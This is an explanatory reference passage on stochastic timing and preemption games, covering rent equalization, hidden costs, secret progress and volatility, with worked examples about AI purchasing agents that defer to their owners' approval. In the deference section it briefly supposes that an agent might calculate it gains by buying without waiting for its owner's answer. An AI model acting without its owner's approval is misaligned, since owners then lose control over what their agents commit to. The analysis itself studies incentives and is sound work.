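*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Steg, 2018) gives a general test for when preemption is unavoidable. It covers equilibria that treat the players equally at every stage, in games where a tie is never the best outcome. In these equilibria, players cannot expect more than they would get by choosing the best time to stop if stopping always gave them the lower of L and F. If leading is worth more than this limit at some date, someone will preempt then. The prospect of preemption makes it less valuable to wait until that date, which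 may lead to preemption at an earlier date, and so on.

In the market example, the lower of L and F never rises above zero, so the firms cannot keep any of the rent. For the cutting machine, L and F are both 100.25 in year 30. A workshop could get less than that by leading if the sole owner's profit is 14, but more if it is 18.

When preemption and joint adoption are both possible, the theory does not determine which will occur. Hendricks reports that Fudenberg and Tirole's model then has the preemption equilibrium and a range of equilibria in which the firms adopt together. According to Hendricks, Fudenberg and Tirole give several arguments for expecting joint adoption at the jointly best date. To rely on those arguments, each workshop has to trust that the other finds them convincing. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, a later paper, models two firms that can invest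 more than once in a market that grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile enough, or average growth is close to the risk-free interest rate, joint adoption at the socially best date is the only equilibrium.

Firms can wait together in these examples because each has existing profits that a rival's move would reduce. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler instead assume that a firm earns the same amount until it invests, whatever its rivals do, which rules out late joint adoption. Firms that waited together would each earn only what a follower earns, and a firm could earn more by leading at a good time. The pump parts fit this assumption because a workshop earns nothing from them before it buys. Two agents bidding for a single lot are therefore less likely to hold back than two firms with established businesses to protect.

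A race can also fail to start because following pays better than leading. In the model of Dutta and colleagues, a new product improves for as long as a firm keeps developing it. If L reaches its peak while F is still higher, one firm enters at that peak with a basic product and the other enters later with a better one. No rent is lost, and the later firm earns more. This happens in their model when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality. In the later version that Hoppe describes, firms hold back only if development is expensive enough.

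### Why the result is limited to two players

Fudenberg and Tirole show that rent equalization does not generally extend to markets with more than two firms. In a two-firm market, the competition ends once the leader adopts, and the follower only has to choose its own best date. If there are three firms, the remaining two still compete with each other after the first adoption, and the leader's payoff depends on whether they race or wait together.

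Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that payoffs are equal again, for any number of firms, if a firm's earnings before it invests do not depend on how many others have invested. Each stage of the contest then has only one outcome, and a firm that has not yet moved is no worse off because another moved early. They also consider a market in which only some of the firms can invest at a profit. Firms compete for the last profitable place by investing earlier, until that investment earns no more than staying out, which earns nothing. Since all payoffs are equal, every other firm earns nothing too.

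## Do waits keep shrinking as rivals multiply?

Waits do not keep shrinking, because nobody gains by acting before T1. Until then, each player would rather let someone else go first. Suppose ten workshops, instead of two, want the pump parts. Buying first still brings the same gain on each day and losing the lot still brings nothing, so the two are still equal on day 2. The first rival moves the purchase from day 10 to day 2, and the other eight only make each agent less likely to get the parts.

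Agents don't wait at all if leading beats following from the start. If the workshops first hear of the offer on day 5, when buying already brings $3,900, every agent orders immediately. If a fair draw decides which order succeeds, each agent can expect $1,950 when there are two agents and $390 when there are ten.

The centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1981, has the same feature. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) describes it as a game in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player either pays a dollar into the other's account, and a referee adds another dollar, or takes the money in its own account and ends the game. Both could grow rich by continuing, but in equilibrium the first player ends the game on the first turn.

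Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler rule out investment at time 0 by assuming that it costs more than a permanent monopoly would earn. Without that assumption, they note, some firms could invest at time 0 and earn more than the later investors, who would all earn the same amount. The threat of preemption could not remove this difference, because no firm can invest before time 0.

More rivals can therefore change the timing only by changing what a player gets from leading or following, or what the players know. (The worked figures below are this reference's own calculations from the published formulas, except where the text credits them to a source.)

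### Rivals with hidden costs

In the pump-parts example, both agents break even on the same day and both know it. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) drops that assumption. An investor and n rivals all watch the value V of one opportunity. V drifts upward with random fluctuations, and the opportunity may vanish at any moment. The first to invest gets V minus its own cost C, and the others get nothing. Each investor knows only its own cost and regards each rival's cost as equally likely to lie anywhere between a lowest value C_L and a highest value C_U.

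Each investor plans to invest as soon as V reaches a threshold. Let V*(C) be the equilibrium threshold for an investor with cost C. V*(C) rises with C, so the investor with the lowest cost invests first.

A simple formula follows if delay itself costs nothing and only rivals make waiting risky. An investor with cost C could use the threshold meant for some other cost m. It would then win only if all n rivals had costs above m, so its expected gain would be proportional to

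[V*(m) − C] · (C_U − m)^n.

In equilibrium, m = C must be the best choice. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero at that point gives

V*′(C) · (C_U − C) = n · [V*(C) − C].

The left side reflects the extra profit from a slightly higher threshold, and the right side reflects the greater risk that a rival invests first. An investor with the highest possible cost cannot hold out for any profit, because even a single rival would undercut it, so V*(C_U) = C_U. The solution is

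V*(C) = C + (C_U − C)/(n + 1) = (nC + C_U)/(n + 1).

The same equation describes bidding in a first-price auction, where a bidder also gives up some profit to improve its chance of winning.

Anderson and colleagues use costs between 50 and 80 and two settings for how V behaves. A lone investor would wait until V reached 1.5 times the investor's cost in one setting and 1.8 times in the other.

| Number of rivals | Threshold if C = 50 | Threshold if C = 65 | Threshold if C = 80 |
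|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 or 90 | 97.5 or 117 | 120 or 144 |
| 1 | 65 | 72.5 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 9 | 53 | 66.5 | 80 |

For an investor with a cost of 50, the markup over cost is 15 with one rival, 10 with two, 3 with nine and 0.3 with 99. In this example, waits keep shrinking as rivals multiply, but each new rival reduces the markup by less than the one before, and the threshold never falls below cost.

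In the full model, delay lowers the expected payoff because the opportunity may vanish. Anderson and colleagues prove that this makes the simple formula an upper bound. With a cost of 50 and two rivals, their full equation gives thresholds of about 57.6 and 58.2 in the two settings, compared with 75 and 90 for a lone investor. The way the value behaves therefore has little effect on the threshold when there are two rivals, though it has a large effect for a lone investor.

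Hidden costs also leave the winner with a profit. Identical rivals compete until the winner only breaks even, but an investor who cannot see its rivals' costs has some reason to wait for a profit. If the workshops' agents did not know each other's break-even days, the pump parts would probably sell a little after the winner's own break-even day.

### When there is room for more than one

Many markets have room for several firms, though each new one reduces the profits of the others. In such markets, a third firm can delay the first move. In an example from Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, a firm alone in a market earns 440 a year, two firms earn 300 each, and three earn 150 each. The cost of entry falls over time. Their formulas give these dates, in years.

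| Firms that can enter | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | | |
| 2 | 10.1 | 13.0 | |
| 3 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 15.9 |

With three firms, the last two compete for second place, which moves the second entry from year 13.0 to year 11.0. The leader would have the market to itself for less time, so it has less reason to pay extra for an early start. In this example it has no reason to, and two firms enter together.

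Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler call this clustering. Two consecutive firms enter at the same time if competition for the later place brings that entry forward to a date before a firm with no rivals would want the earlier place. This happens when the profits from the two places are close. If two firms earned 240 each instead of 300, second place would be worth less, and the firms would enter separately, the first in year 10.5 and the second in year 12.4. With more firms, larger clusters are possible.

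Researchers who studied cash machines in banks and optical scanners in grocery stores found that one firm's adoption sped up adoption by others. They attributed this to firms learning from one another or to customers spreading information. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that preemption alone can make firms bunch together, without any learning. An observer who sees two purchasing agents buy within the same second therefore can't conclude from the timing that one copied the other.

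*Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (Bouis, Huisman and Kort, 2006) extends the calculation to ten firms in a market where demand fluctuates. Entry costs 10, and each firm invests when demand reaches a trigger level, so a higher trigger means later entry.

| Firms that can enter | Trigger for the first entry | First firm's net gain at entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.21 | 7.58 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
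| 3 | 1.51 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.0002 |

The trigger alternately rises and falls as firms are added because each new firm changes the contest for the next place. A third firm brings the second entry forward, which makes leading less attractive. A fourth firm brings the third entry forward, which makes second place less attractive and delays the second entry, so leading becomes more attractive again. The swings soon fade, and the trigger settles near 1.48.

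The first rival causes nearly all of the hurry. Later rivals remove the leader's small remaining profit, but they do not make it move earlier than it would with only one. A firm that could keep the market to itself forever would break even at a trigger of about 1.26. The leader's trigger stays above that, however many rivals it has, because the leader expects to share the market.

### Secret progress

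In the pump-parts example, each agent knows exactly what the other would gain by buying today, but competitors in research usually don't know this about each other. Hopenhayn and Squintani model two firms that work on similar inventions. Each firm's invention improves by random amounts at random moments, and only that firm sees the improvements. Either firm can end the contest by filing for a patent on what it has so far.

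In the model's equilibrium, each firm files for a patent once its invention is worth more than a threshold, which falls over time. At the start, a firm can safely keep working because its rival has had little time to make progress. Later, the rival has probably made progress and may be close to filing, so a firm that has seen no patent for a long time is willing to file a less valuable invention.

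Suppose improvements come once a year on average and add an average of $1 million each, with exponentially distributed sizes. Continuing the research costs nothing, the firm that files second gets nothing, and the discount rate is 10% a year. A firm with no rival would wait until its invention was worth $10 million, when a year's interest on that value equals the average yearly improvement. With a secret rival, the threshold starts just below $10 million and falls towards $0.91 million. In the limit, a firm acts as if its rival will file at the next improvement, which is a year away on average. Waiting then adds $1 million a year on average, but the firm loses the whole value of its invention if the rival files first.

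If each firm could see the other's progress, the contest would end much sooner, because the firms would undercut each other as the two workshops do. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, this undercutting takes the firms at once to the low threshold that they would approach only slowly under secrecy. In the example, one firm would file by the time the two inventions were worth $1.82 million together.

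Secrecy therefore lengthens waits, and the firms may be better off. Hopenhayn and Squintani compare the competitors with a team that shares all its information and profits. If each firm's payoff depends only on its own invention, the competitors always stop waiting earlier than the team would, so secrecy brings them closer to their best joint outcome. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that leaks may help explain why patenting has accelerated since the mid-1980s.

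In the same model, stronger patents can lead firms to file later. They make today's invention more valuable, which is a reason to file, but they also make future improvements more valuable, which is a reason to wait. The second effect can be larger when research is expensive compared with developing the finished invention.

The length of the wait also depends on how often rivals make discoveries. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, study researchers who have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to let an idea mature before publishing it. They find that research quality responds differently when researchers get better at discovering ideas than when they get better at developing them. One reason is that if everyone discovers ideas faster, a rival is more likely to be holding one already, which makes waiting riskier. When researchers differ in ability, the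 more efficient one lets its ideas mature for longer because it has less to fear from its opponent than the opponent does from it.

### A rival's silence as bad news

A firm in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model knows what its own invention is worth, but in other contests no firm is sure that the prize is worth having. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that test the same risky project. Investing costs a fixed amount, and it pays off only for the first investor and only if the project is good. Each firm's own tests will eventually fail if the project is bad and never fail if it is good, so a firm grows more confident the longer it goes without a failure.

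Suppose the project costs $7 million and would earn $10 million if it is good, which is as likely as not. A firm breaks even when it is 70% sure. If the project is bad, a firm's tests reveal this at a rate of 0.8 per year. (Bobtcheff and colleagues use the same proportions in an illustration.)

If the firms must publish every failure immediately, two firms invest after about 6.4 months without a failure, when they reach 70% confidence. Ten firms produce evidence five times as fast, so they invest after 1.3 months. In this case waits shrink towards zero as rivals multiply, because the firms wait for a set level of confidence rather than a set date, and more firms reach that level sooner.

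If the firms keep failures to themselves, each has only its own tests to go on, and the earliest anyone invests is 12.7 months, whether there are two firms or ten. The firms also have a new reason for caution, because a firm that finds a failure drops out quietly, and a rival that has not invested may therefore know that the project is bad. A firm is more likely to be the first to invest when the others have found a failure. Bobtcheff and colleagues call this a winner's curse, a term for the tendency of an auction's winner to be the bidder who has overestimated the prize.

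The winner's curse rules out an equilibrium in which every firm picks a definite date. If two firms both planned to invest on the same day, each would do better to go slightly earlier, because it would win more often and winning would be weaker evidence that the other had dropped out. Firms therefore choose their dates at random. In the two-firm example, half of the planned dates fall after 20 months.

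Secrecy causes delay in both models. It makes Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms less afraid that a rival will move first, and it leaves the firms that test a risky project knowing less about that project.

The extra waiting brings no profit. Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that every firm's expected profit is zero, however many firms there are and however much they publish. Firms that learn faster invest sooner, at the same 70% confidence. In the example, three in seven bad projects get an investor, whether failures are public or secret. A planner who could choose when to invest would wait longer, and would gain from seeing more test results.

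The zero-profit result holds only if the firms are identical and second place is worth nothing. If one firm publishes fewer of its failures than its rival, it learns faster and earns a profit. Firms also keep some profit if the losers get something.

Two empirical studies that they cite bear on these assumptions. Krieger found in 2021 that drug companies were more likely to abandon a project after a rival with similar technology gave up, even though the risk of preemption had fallen. This suggests that firms learn from their rivals. Hill and Stein estimate that molecular biology papers that lose the race to publish receive only 20% fewer citations. Coming second in that field therefore still brings substantial recognition, so researchers have less reason to hurry than a winner-take-all model implies.

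### When the value of the prize fluctuates

A player who waits learns whether the prize's value rises or falls, and can stay out if it falls. This option to wait is worth more when the value is more volatile, so a lone investor in a volatile market waits for a higher value before committing.

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, notes that the option to wait becomes worthless when two identical rivals compete for a single prize that goes to whoever acts first, because each keeps trying to act before the other until acting would only break even. Volatility then has no effect on the value at which the first firm acts.

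Her own model is less extreme because a firm that starts second can still win. Two firms can each pay to start a research project aimed at the same patent, whose value fluctuates. Once a project has started, its chance of success per unit of time is constant, and the first firm to succeed wins everything.

Suppose a project costs $1 million to start and then succeeds at a rate of 2% a year. The discount rate is 5%, and the patent's value has no upward or downward trend. A lone project would break even if the patent were worth $3.5 million. The table shows how high the value must be, in millions of dollars, before firms start.

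| Yearly volatility | A lone firm starts at | In a race, the first firm starts at | In a race, the second firm starts at | If both hold back, both start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5 | 4.9 | 7.6 | not an equilibrium |
| 50% | 14.9 | 9.8 | 15.8 | 19.2 |

Volatility delays the first start even in a race. At 50% volatility, there can also be a second equilibrium in which both firms wait longer than a lone firm would. Weeds explains that once one firm starts, the other risks losing the patent while it waits, so it starts sooner than it otherwise would have. Both firms know that starting would set off a race, and they prefer to put it off. She compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the course, until one tries to break away and sets off a sprint.

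Both firms do better by waiting than by racing, so Weeds expects them to wait where they can. This can delay research more than open cooperation would. Two firms that planned together would start one project before the patent's value reached $19.2 million and the other after.

In the model of Bouis and colleagues, too, greater volatility delays every firm's entry and makes the first two of three firms more likely to enter together. The second firm to move can still gain in both models. The second buyer gets nothing from the lot of pump parts, however, so a volatile price would not stop the workshops from racing to the break-even point.

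The table below lists how each condition affects the wait before the first move.

| Condition | Effect on the wait | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leading beats following from the start | Falls to zero | Nobody gains by letting a rival go first |
| One identical rival for a single prize | Shortens to T1 | Each player undercuts the other until leading pays no more than following |
| More identical rivals for that prize | No change | The first rival has already removed the gain from waiting |
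| More rivals whose costs are hidden | Shortens by less each time | The markup over cost shrinks but stays above zero |
| A third firm in a market with room for all | Usually lengthens, compared with two firms | Competition for second place makes leading less valuable |
| Secret progress | Lengthens | A player cannot tell whether its rival is about to act |
| A long silence while progress is secret | Shortens what remains | The rival has probably come close to acting |
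| Secret test results | Lengthens | Players know less, and a rival's silence may be bad news |
| More firms that publish their test results | Shortens towards zero | Evidence builds up faster |
| Volatile value, with something left for the second mover | Lengthens | Waiting keeps some of its option value |
| Volatile value, with a single prize for identical rivals | No change in the value at which the first player acts | Preemption removes the option value |

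## What happens when only one agent waits for approval?

A leader moves at T1 only because its rival is ready to move a moment later, as Riedel and Steg stress. An agent that cannot act without approval poses no such threat, so a rival that knows this can wait beyond T1.

(The analysis of deference in this section is this reference's own. It applies the published models to a case that they do not discuss, and the text names the source of any result that comes from one.)

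Steg uses "preemption region" for the times when both players would gain by leading. If agent A must wait for its owner's approval, it cannot compete until she gives it, so the region starts at T1 or at the date of approval, whichever is later. Until then, agent B has an ordinary timing problem with a deadline. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) analyzes a problem like this, in which only one firm can move before the preemption region begins, and that firm gets the follower payoff if it has not moved by then.

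### A known approval date

In the market example from earlier, entry costs 40, T1 is year 13.9, T2 is year 27.7 and the follower gets nothing. Suppose agent A cannot enter before year H, when its owner will approve, and agent B knows this. (The unit of time is arbitrary. If the growth and discount rates were per minute, the same figures would describe minutes.)

If H is before T1, agent A is ready when the race starts, so nothing changes. If H is between T1 and T2, agent B enters just before H, because from H onwards the two agents would race and agent B's expected payoff would be no more than the zero a follower gets. If H is later than T2, agent B enters at T2, as it would if agent A did not exist.

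| Agent A's approval date | First entry | Agent B's gain | Agent A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | Year 13.9, by either agent | 0 | 0 |
| Year 16 | Just before year 16, by B | 0.91 | 0 |
| Year 20 | Just before year 20, by B | 1.94 | 0 |
| Year 30 | Year 27.7, by B | 2.5 | 0 |

Agent A gains nothing in any of these cases, but it would also gain nothing if neither agent waited, because the race uses up the whole rent. Waiting therefore leaves agent A no worse off here, and agent B gains up to 2.5 from it.

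The pump parts example works the same way. If agent A's owner will answer on day 6, agent B buys just before then and gains about $4,800. If she will answer on day 10 or later, agent B buys on day 10 and gains $6,400. The dealer is worse off because the parts sell later and at a lower price.

The cost to agent A is exactly zero only if the agents can act at any instant. If the dealer takes orders once a day, two agents that do not wait both order on day 3, and each can expect $750. Agent A gives up that $750 if its owner answers after day 3. If the dealer takes orders every hour, agent A gives up about $33.

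Agent B will wait only if it is sure that agent A will too. It may not be sure if agent A decides by calculation whether to ask for approval. From day 2 onwards, agent A could gain by buying without an answer, and it gains nothing if agent B buys first, so the calculation may favor buying at once. Agent B can work this out and would then buy on day 2 itself. Agent B could wait if it could verify that agent A follows a fixed rule of waiting for approval, or if a bank held agent A's payment until the owner signed.

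### When waiting helps the agent that waits

The follower often gets something, and it may get more if the leader moves later. In the cutting-machine example, a workshop's profit falls from $10,000 to $7,200 a year when its rival buys the machine, so each year the rival delays is worth $2,800 to the workshop.

Suppose a workshop earns $18,000 a year while it is the only one with the machine, so that the workshops race if neither agent needs approval. The table shows what happens if agent A needs approval both to lead and to follow, and agent B knows when it will come. (Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, valued today.)

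| Agent A's approval date | Agent B buys in | B's workshop gets | A's workshop gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | Year 1.2, if it leads | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Year 5 | Just before year 5 | 98.4 | 86.6 |
| Year 10 | Year 9.2 | 102.7 | 92.4 |
| Never | Year 9.2 | 116.0 | 88.8 |

Agent A's workshop is better off in every case where agent A has to wait. Even if approval never came and the workshop kept its old machine forever, it would get 88.8, about 10 more than it gets by racing, since the race is so wasteful. Approval in year 10 is better still, because by then agent B has bought the new machine at the best date for a leader, and agent A can follow at the best date for a follower, year 16.6.

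Pawlina and Kort (2004), in *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly*, find a similar effect when one firm's investment costs more than the other's. Over a certain range, a further rise in the weaker firm's cost increases that firm's value. It becomes less of a threat, so the stronger firm invests later. The weaker firm then keeps its old profits for longer, which more than makes up for its higher cost.

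They also find that a handicap can start a race to invest first. If two firms with similar costs would have invested together at a late date, a slightly larger cost difference can prevent this and leave both worse off. The lower-cost firm now expects its rival to follow later, which makes leading more attractive. The higher-cost firm foresees this and tries to invest first.

Slow approval can also disrupt joint waiting, even though agent A cannot race while it waits for approval. Suppose the sole owner of the cutting machine earns $14,000 a year instead of $18,000. Without any approval requirement, the workshops may either race, for 89.9 each, or wait together until year 30, for 100.25 each. If agent A's approval will come in year 18, the race cannot happen, because by then neither workshop gains by leading. Both can still wait until year 30. But if approval will not come until year 25, agent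 B does better by buying in year 16.1 and being the only owner for almost nine years. Its workshop then gets 101.5, while agent A's gets 96.8, which is more than it would get from racing but less than from waiting together.

### An uncertain approval date

Agent B will rarely know exactly when agent A's owner will reply. Suppose that, in the market example, the owner approves at a constant rate η of 0.05 a year from year 0 onwards, which is an average wait of 20 years. Suppose also that agent A enters at T1 or when it gets approval, whichever is later. This rule keeps the calculation simple, but agent A could do better with a different one.

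The chance that approval has not come by year t is e^(−ηt). Agent B gets L(t) if it enters at t before agent A does, and otherwise nothing, so it chooses t to maximize L(t)e^(−ηt). Setting the derivative to zero gives

e^(μt) = [(r − μ)C/P] · [(r + η)/(r − μ + η)].

When η is zero, this is the formula for T2. As η grows, the second bracket approaches 1 and the date approaches T1. At a rate of 0.05, or an average wait of 20 years, agent B plans to enter in year 22.0. It would plan to enter in year 17.5 if the average wait were 5 years, and in year 26.0 if the wait were 100 years.

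| Approval comes | Probability | Who enters | Entrant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 13.9 | 1/2 | A, in year 13.9 | 0 |
| Between years 13.9 and 22.0 | 1/6 | A, on approval | 1.30 on average |
| After year 22.0 | 1/3 | B, in year 22.0 | 2.22 |

Agent A therefore gets approval before agent B acts in two cases out of three. Agent A's expected gain is about 0.22 and agent B's is about 0.74, while both would gain nothing if neither waited for approval. Agent A benefits from having to wait because agent B delays entry, which leaves several years in which entry is profitable and agent A may be free to enter.

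Both agents would gain more if the owner waited until year 13.9 to consider the request. Agent B would still plan to enter in year 22.0, and the chance of approval before then would fall to one in three. But agent A's expected gain would double to 0.43 and agent B's to 1.48, because agent A would no longer get approval early and enter in year 13.9 for no gain.

If agent A has approval by year 5 and agent B plans to wait until year 22.0, agent A has no good reason to enter in year 13.9. If the approval is secret, agent A would do better to enter just before agent B. Agent B would expect this and move earlier, and agent A would adjust in turn.

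Bobtcheff and Mariotti solve a closely related problem, in which both players become able to move at random, secret times and neither knows whether the other is active until one of them moves. In their equilibrium, players who become active early choose when to move from a range of dates. Later dates in the range bring higher payoffs but a greater risk of losing. Players who become active after that range move at once.

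The method also works when only agent A has to wait for approval. Agent A enters between years 15.5 and 22.0 if it has approval by then, and agent B chooses a date in the same range. Entering in year 15.5 is worth 0.74 for certain. Later dates are worth more if the agent wins, but the risk of losing the race keeps the average at 0.74. The expected gains, before anyone knows when approval will come, are as follows.

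| Who needs approval, at a rate of 0.05 a year | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Both agents do better when one of them waits than when neither does, but each would rather its rival be the one to wait. The last two rows also show that agent B would lose 0.12 by adopting the same requirement. An approval requirement therefore helps an agent if its rival has none and hurts it if its rival already has one.

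Agent A gains only if the approval is secret or agent A can act on it faster than agent B. If agent B saw the approval immediately and could act in the same instant, the two would race and agent A's expected gain would be zero.

Agent A's owner may also refuse, in which case agent B has no competitor. *Dynkin ghost games with asymmetry and consolation* (2024) models players who are unsure whether a rival exists. Each player must weigh the benefit of waiting until the best time to move alone against the risk that a rival exists and moves first. A one-in-five chance that agent A's owner refuses is worth at least 0.5 to agent B, since agent B could plan to enter at T2 and would gain 2.5 if the owner refused.

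### When waiting is expensive

Agent A loses nothing by waiting in the market example, because the race would have left it with no gain. An agent with an advantage over its rival has more to lose. Suppose it costs agent A 36 to enter and agent B 40. Agent B would lose money by entering before year 13.9, so agent A can safely wait until just before then, enter first and gain 1.0. If agent A has to wait for approval beyond that date, agent B enters first and agent A loses that gain.

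Pawlina and Kort describe the same pattern in markets with fluctuating demand. When the two firms race, the low-cost firm always leads, even if the cost difference is tiny. It invests when its rival would first be willing to lead, or sooner if it prefers. It ends up better off than it would as the follower, so rent equalization does not hold between unequal firms.

The next table varies agent A's cost while agent B's stays at 40. The last column shows what agent A gives up if approval comes after year 27.7.

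| Agent A's entry cost | If neither waits, who enters first | A's gain | B's gain | A's loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A, in year 13.9 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 36 | A, in year 13.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 40 | Either, in year 13.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 44 | B, in year 15.8 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |

At a cost of 20, agent A would choose year 13.9 even without a rival. At or below this cost, agent B's presence does not affect agent A, as long as approval comes in time. This threshold is half of agent B's cost because r/(r − μ) is 2 in this example.

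Agent A loses nothing if approval comes in year 13, whatever its entry cost in the table. If approval comes in year 14, it loses everything it would have gained, and any further delay affects only agent B. An owner deciding how quickly to answer therefore needs to estimate when the rival will break even, and her own best date is of little use.

Pawlina and Kort estimate how much a firm might pay to be the stronger of two competitors. In their numerical example, two firms bid for a subsidy that lowers the winner's investment cost from $120 million to $100 million. That $20 million saving is worth $7.09 million today, since the winner will not invest for some time. A firm would still bid up to $10.20 million, because the winner becomes the low-cost leader and its rival becomes the follower.

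A fast owner can give agent A an advantage of this kind. In the pump-parts example, the parts have an 80% chance of fitting. Buying them on day 2 without knowing whether they fit breaks even on average, gaining $3,600 if they fit and losing $14,400 if they do not. Suppose agent A's owner answers by day 2 and agent B, which asks nobody, can see her answer. Suppose also that whether the parts fit one workshop's pumps is independent of whether they fit the other's.

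If she agrees, agent A buys on day 2, just ahead of agent B, and gains $3,600. If she refuses, agent B has no competitor and waits until day 10 to buy. On average, agent A's workshop gains $2,880 and agent B's gains $1,280, whereas both would gain nothing if neither agent asked for approval. If she answers on day 3, agent B buys first and she gains nothing from her ability to spot bad parts.

An agent that waits for approval can also lose profit when the agents cannot see each other's costs. In the simple version of the model by Anderson and colleagues, with one rival and costs between 50 and 80, an investor with cost C wins with probability (80 − C)/30 and then makes a profit of (80 − C)/2. The expected profit, averaged over all possible costs, is 5, and an agent whose approval always arrives too late gives this up. A rival that knows this gains, because it can wait as long as a lone investor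 would.

Hendricks finds that firms also keep some rents if each slightly doubts that its rival can move first. The leader then earns more than the follower, so an agent that truly cannot lead always gets the smaller share.

Keeping deference secret wastes much of its benefit. If agent B does not know or does not believe that agent A needs approval, agent B moves as early as it would against a rival that didn't need approval. In the cutting-machine example with a sole owner's profit of $18,000, agent B then buys in year 1.2. Agent A's workshop gets 78.7 instead of the 92.4 it would get if agent B knew that approval would come in year 10. In the market example, agent B enters in year 13.9 and gains nothing, so agent B bears the loss from its own disbelief.

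### Agents, owners and everyone else

In the figures so far, an agent's payoff is the same as its owner's, as in the off-switch game. In Overman and Bayati's model, the agent's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned to expect, which can differ from its owner's gains or losses.

For example, a developer might train agent A with a reward for each machine it buys before a rival does. Waiting until year 10 for approval of the cutting machine would then count as a failure, although it leaves the owner $13,700 better off than racing. An agent rewarded for asking could make the opposite mistake. In the market example, it might wait past year 13.9 even with an entry cost of 20, and lose its owner 5.0. A claim that the agent "loses" by waiting is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the loss is in the agent's reward or the owner's payoff.

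The delay also affects customers, who are not players in these games. When only agent A waits and approval comes late, customers in the market example get the service in year 27.7 instead of year 13.9. Suppose customers' yearly benefit from the service, after subtracting what they pay, is half of what the firm earns from it each year. They then lose 2.5 from the delay, exactly what agent B gains. If their benefit is larger than that, one-sided waiting leaves firms and customers together worse off.

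Pawlina and Kort prove that in their model customers always do better when one firm invests before the other than when both invest together at a late date. Society as a whole also does better if the investment cost is low, because the earlier service is worth the expense, but it gains from postponing the investment if the cost is high.

Riordan (1992), in *Regulation and Preemptive Technology Adoption*, similarly finds that price and entry rules in many cases slow adoption and make society better off, because they make preemption less attractive. These rules can also discourage one firm so much that the order of adoption changes, with one firm adopting sooner and the other later. An approval requirement that applies to only one firm can also reverse the order, as it does when agent A's entry cost is 36.

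People outside the market may suffer if the action itself is harmful. Suppose that entering the market would pollute a river, that neither firm would pay for the damage, and that agent A's owner would refuse to approve entry for this reason. Agent B enters anyway. If both firms have costs of 40, the refusal delays the pollution from year 13.9 to year 27.7 at the latest. The delay may help, especially if somebody finds a cleaner method in the meantime, but it does not prevent the harm.

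The outcome can also be worse than if agent A had never asked for approval, because its owner's caution protects outsiders only from what agent A does. Suppose agent A has the lower cost and would have entered with a filter on its plant's outflow, while agent B would enter without one. If agent A's owner takes too long to approve a plan she would have accepted, agent B enters first and its plant pollutes the river more than agent A's would have.

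On the other hand, a rival that no longer fears preemption may be more careful. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models players who can gather evidence before taking a risky action. A lone player keeps learning until it is confident enough to act. Fear of preemption leads players who start out fairly optimistic to gather less evidence and take the risky action sooner.

When only one agent waits for approval, the other can become much more cautious. In the previous section's example of a risky project, competing firms invest as soon as they are 70% sure that the project is good, and three in seven bad projects get an investor. If agent B knows that agent A will wait several years for approval, it can test alone. With a discount rate of 10% a year, agent B tests for 3.8 years and invests when it is about 95% sure, so only one in 21 bad projects gets an investor. If bad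 projects also harm outsiders, agent A's waiting protects outsiders because agent B invests in fewer bad projects.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models one-sided restraint between two countries that develop AI. The follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this source of progress runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The leader can pause for that long without being overtaken, much as agent A can wait until T1.

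Gan's figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. In the scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing its safety research. But a one-sided monthly ceiling on risk raises the chance to 97%, and a one-sided rule that makes researchers use older models raises it to 87%.

Both rules make the leader's own program safer, but they slow it down late in the process, when its systems are already very capable. This lets the less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. The results also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programs.

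Anthropic, an AI developer, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of Anthropic's commitments therefore depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

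It also promises to delay if necessary to match its competitors' safeguards when all those with such models can make a strong case for safety. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not commit to doing so.

Gan's results support the first of these commitments, since a pause within the leader's margin removes much of the risk. They only partly support the argument against pausing alone, because a lone pause in the model made the world much safer as long as it ended within 12 months. The restraint that backfired was a slowdown at the wrong stage.

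## Can a few deferential agents slow down rivals that do not defer?

In the previous section, agent B could safely wait beyond T1 because it knew that agent A needed approval. In a larger market, agent B may know only that some agents wait for approval, but not which ones. Hendricks studied similar uncertainty among firms and found that even a small chance of facing a rival that cannot move first makes the others delay for a while.

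(The comparison of Hendricks's firms to AI agents is this reference's own. So are the worked figures below, unless the text credits them to a source.)

### Innovators and imitators

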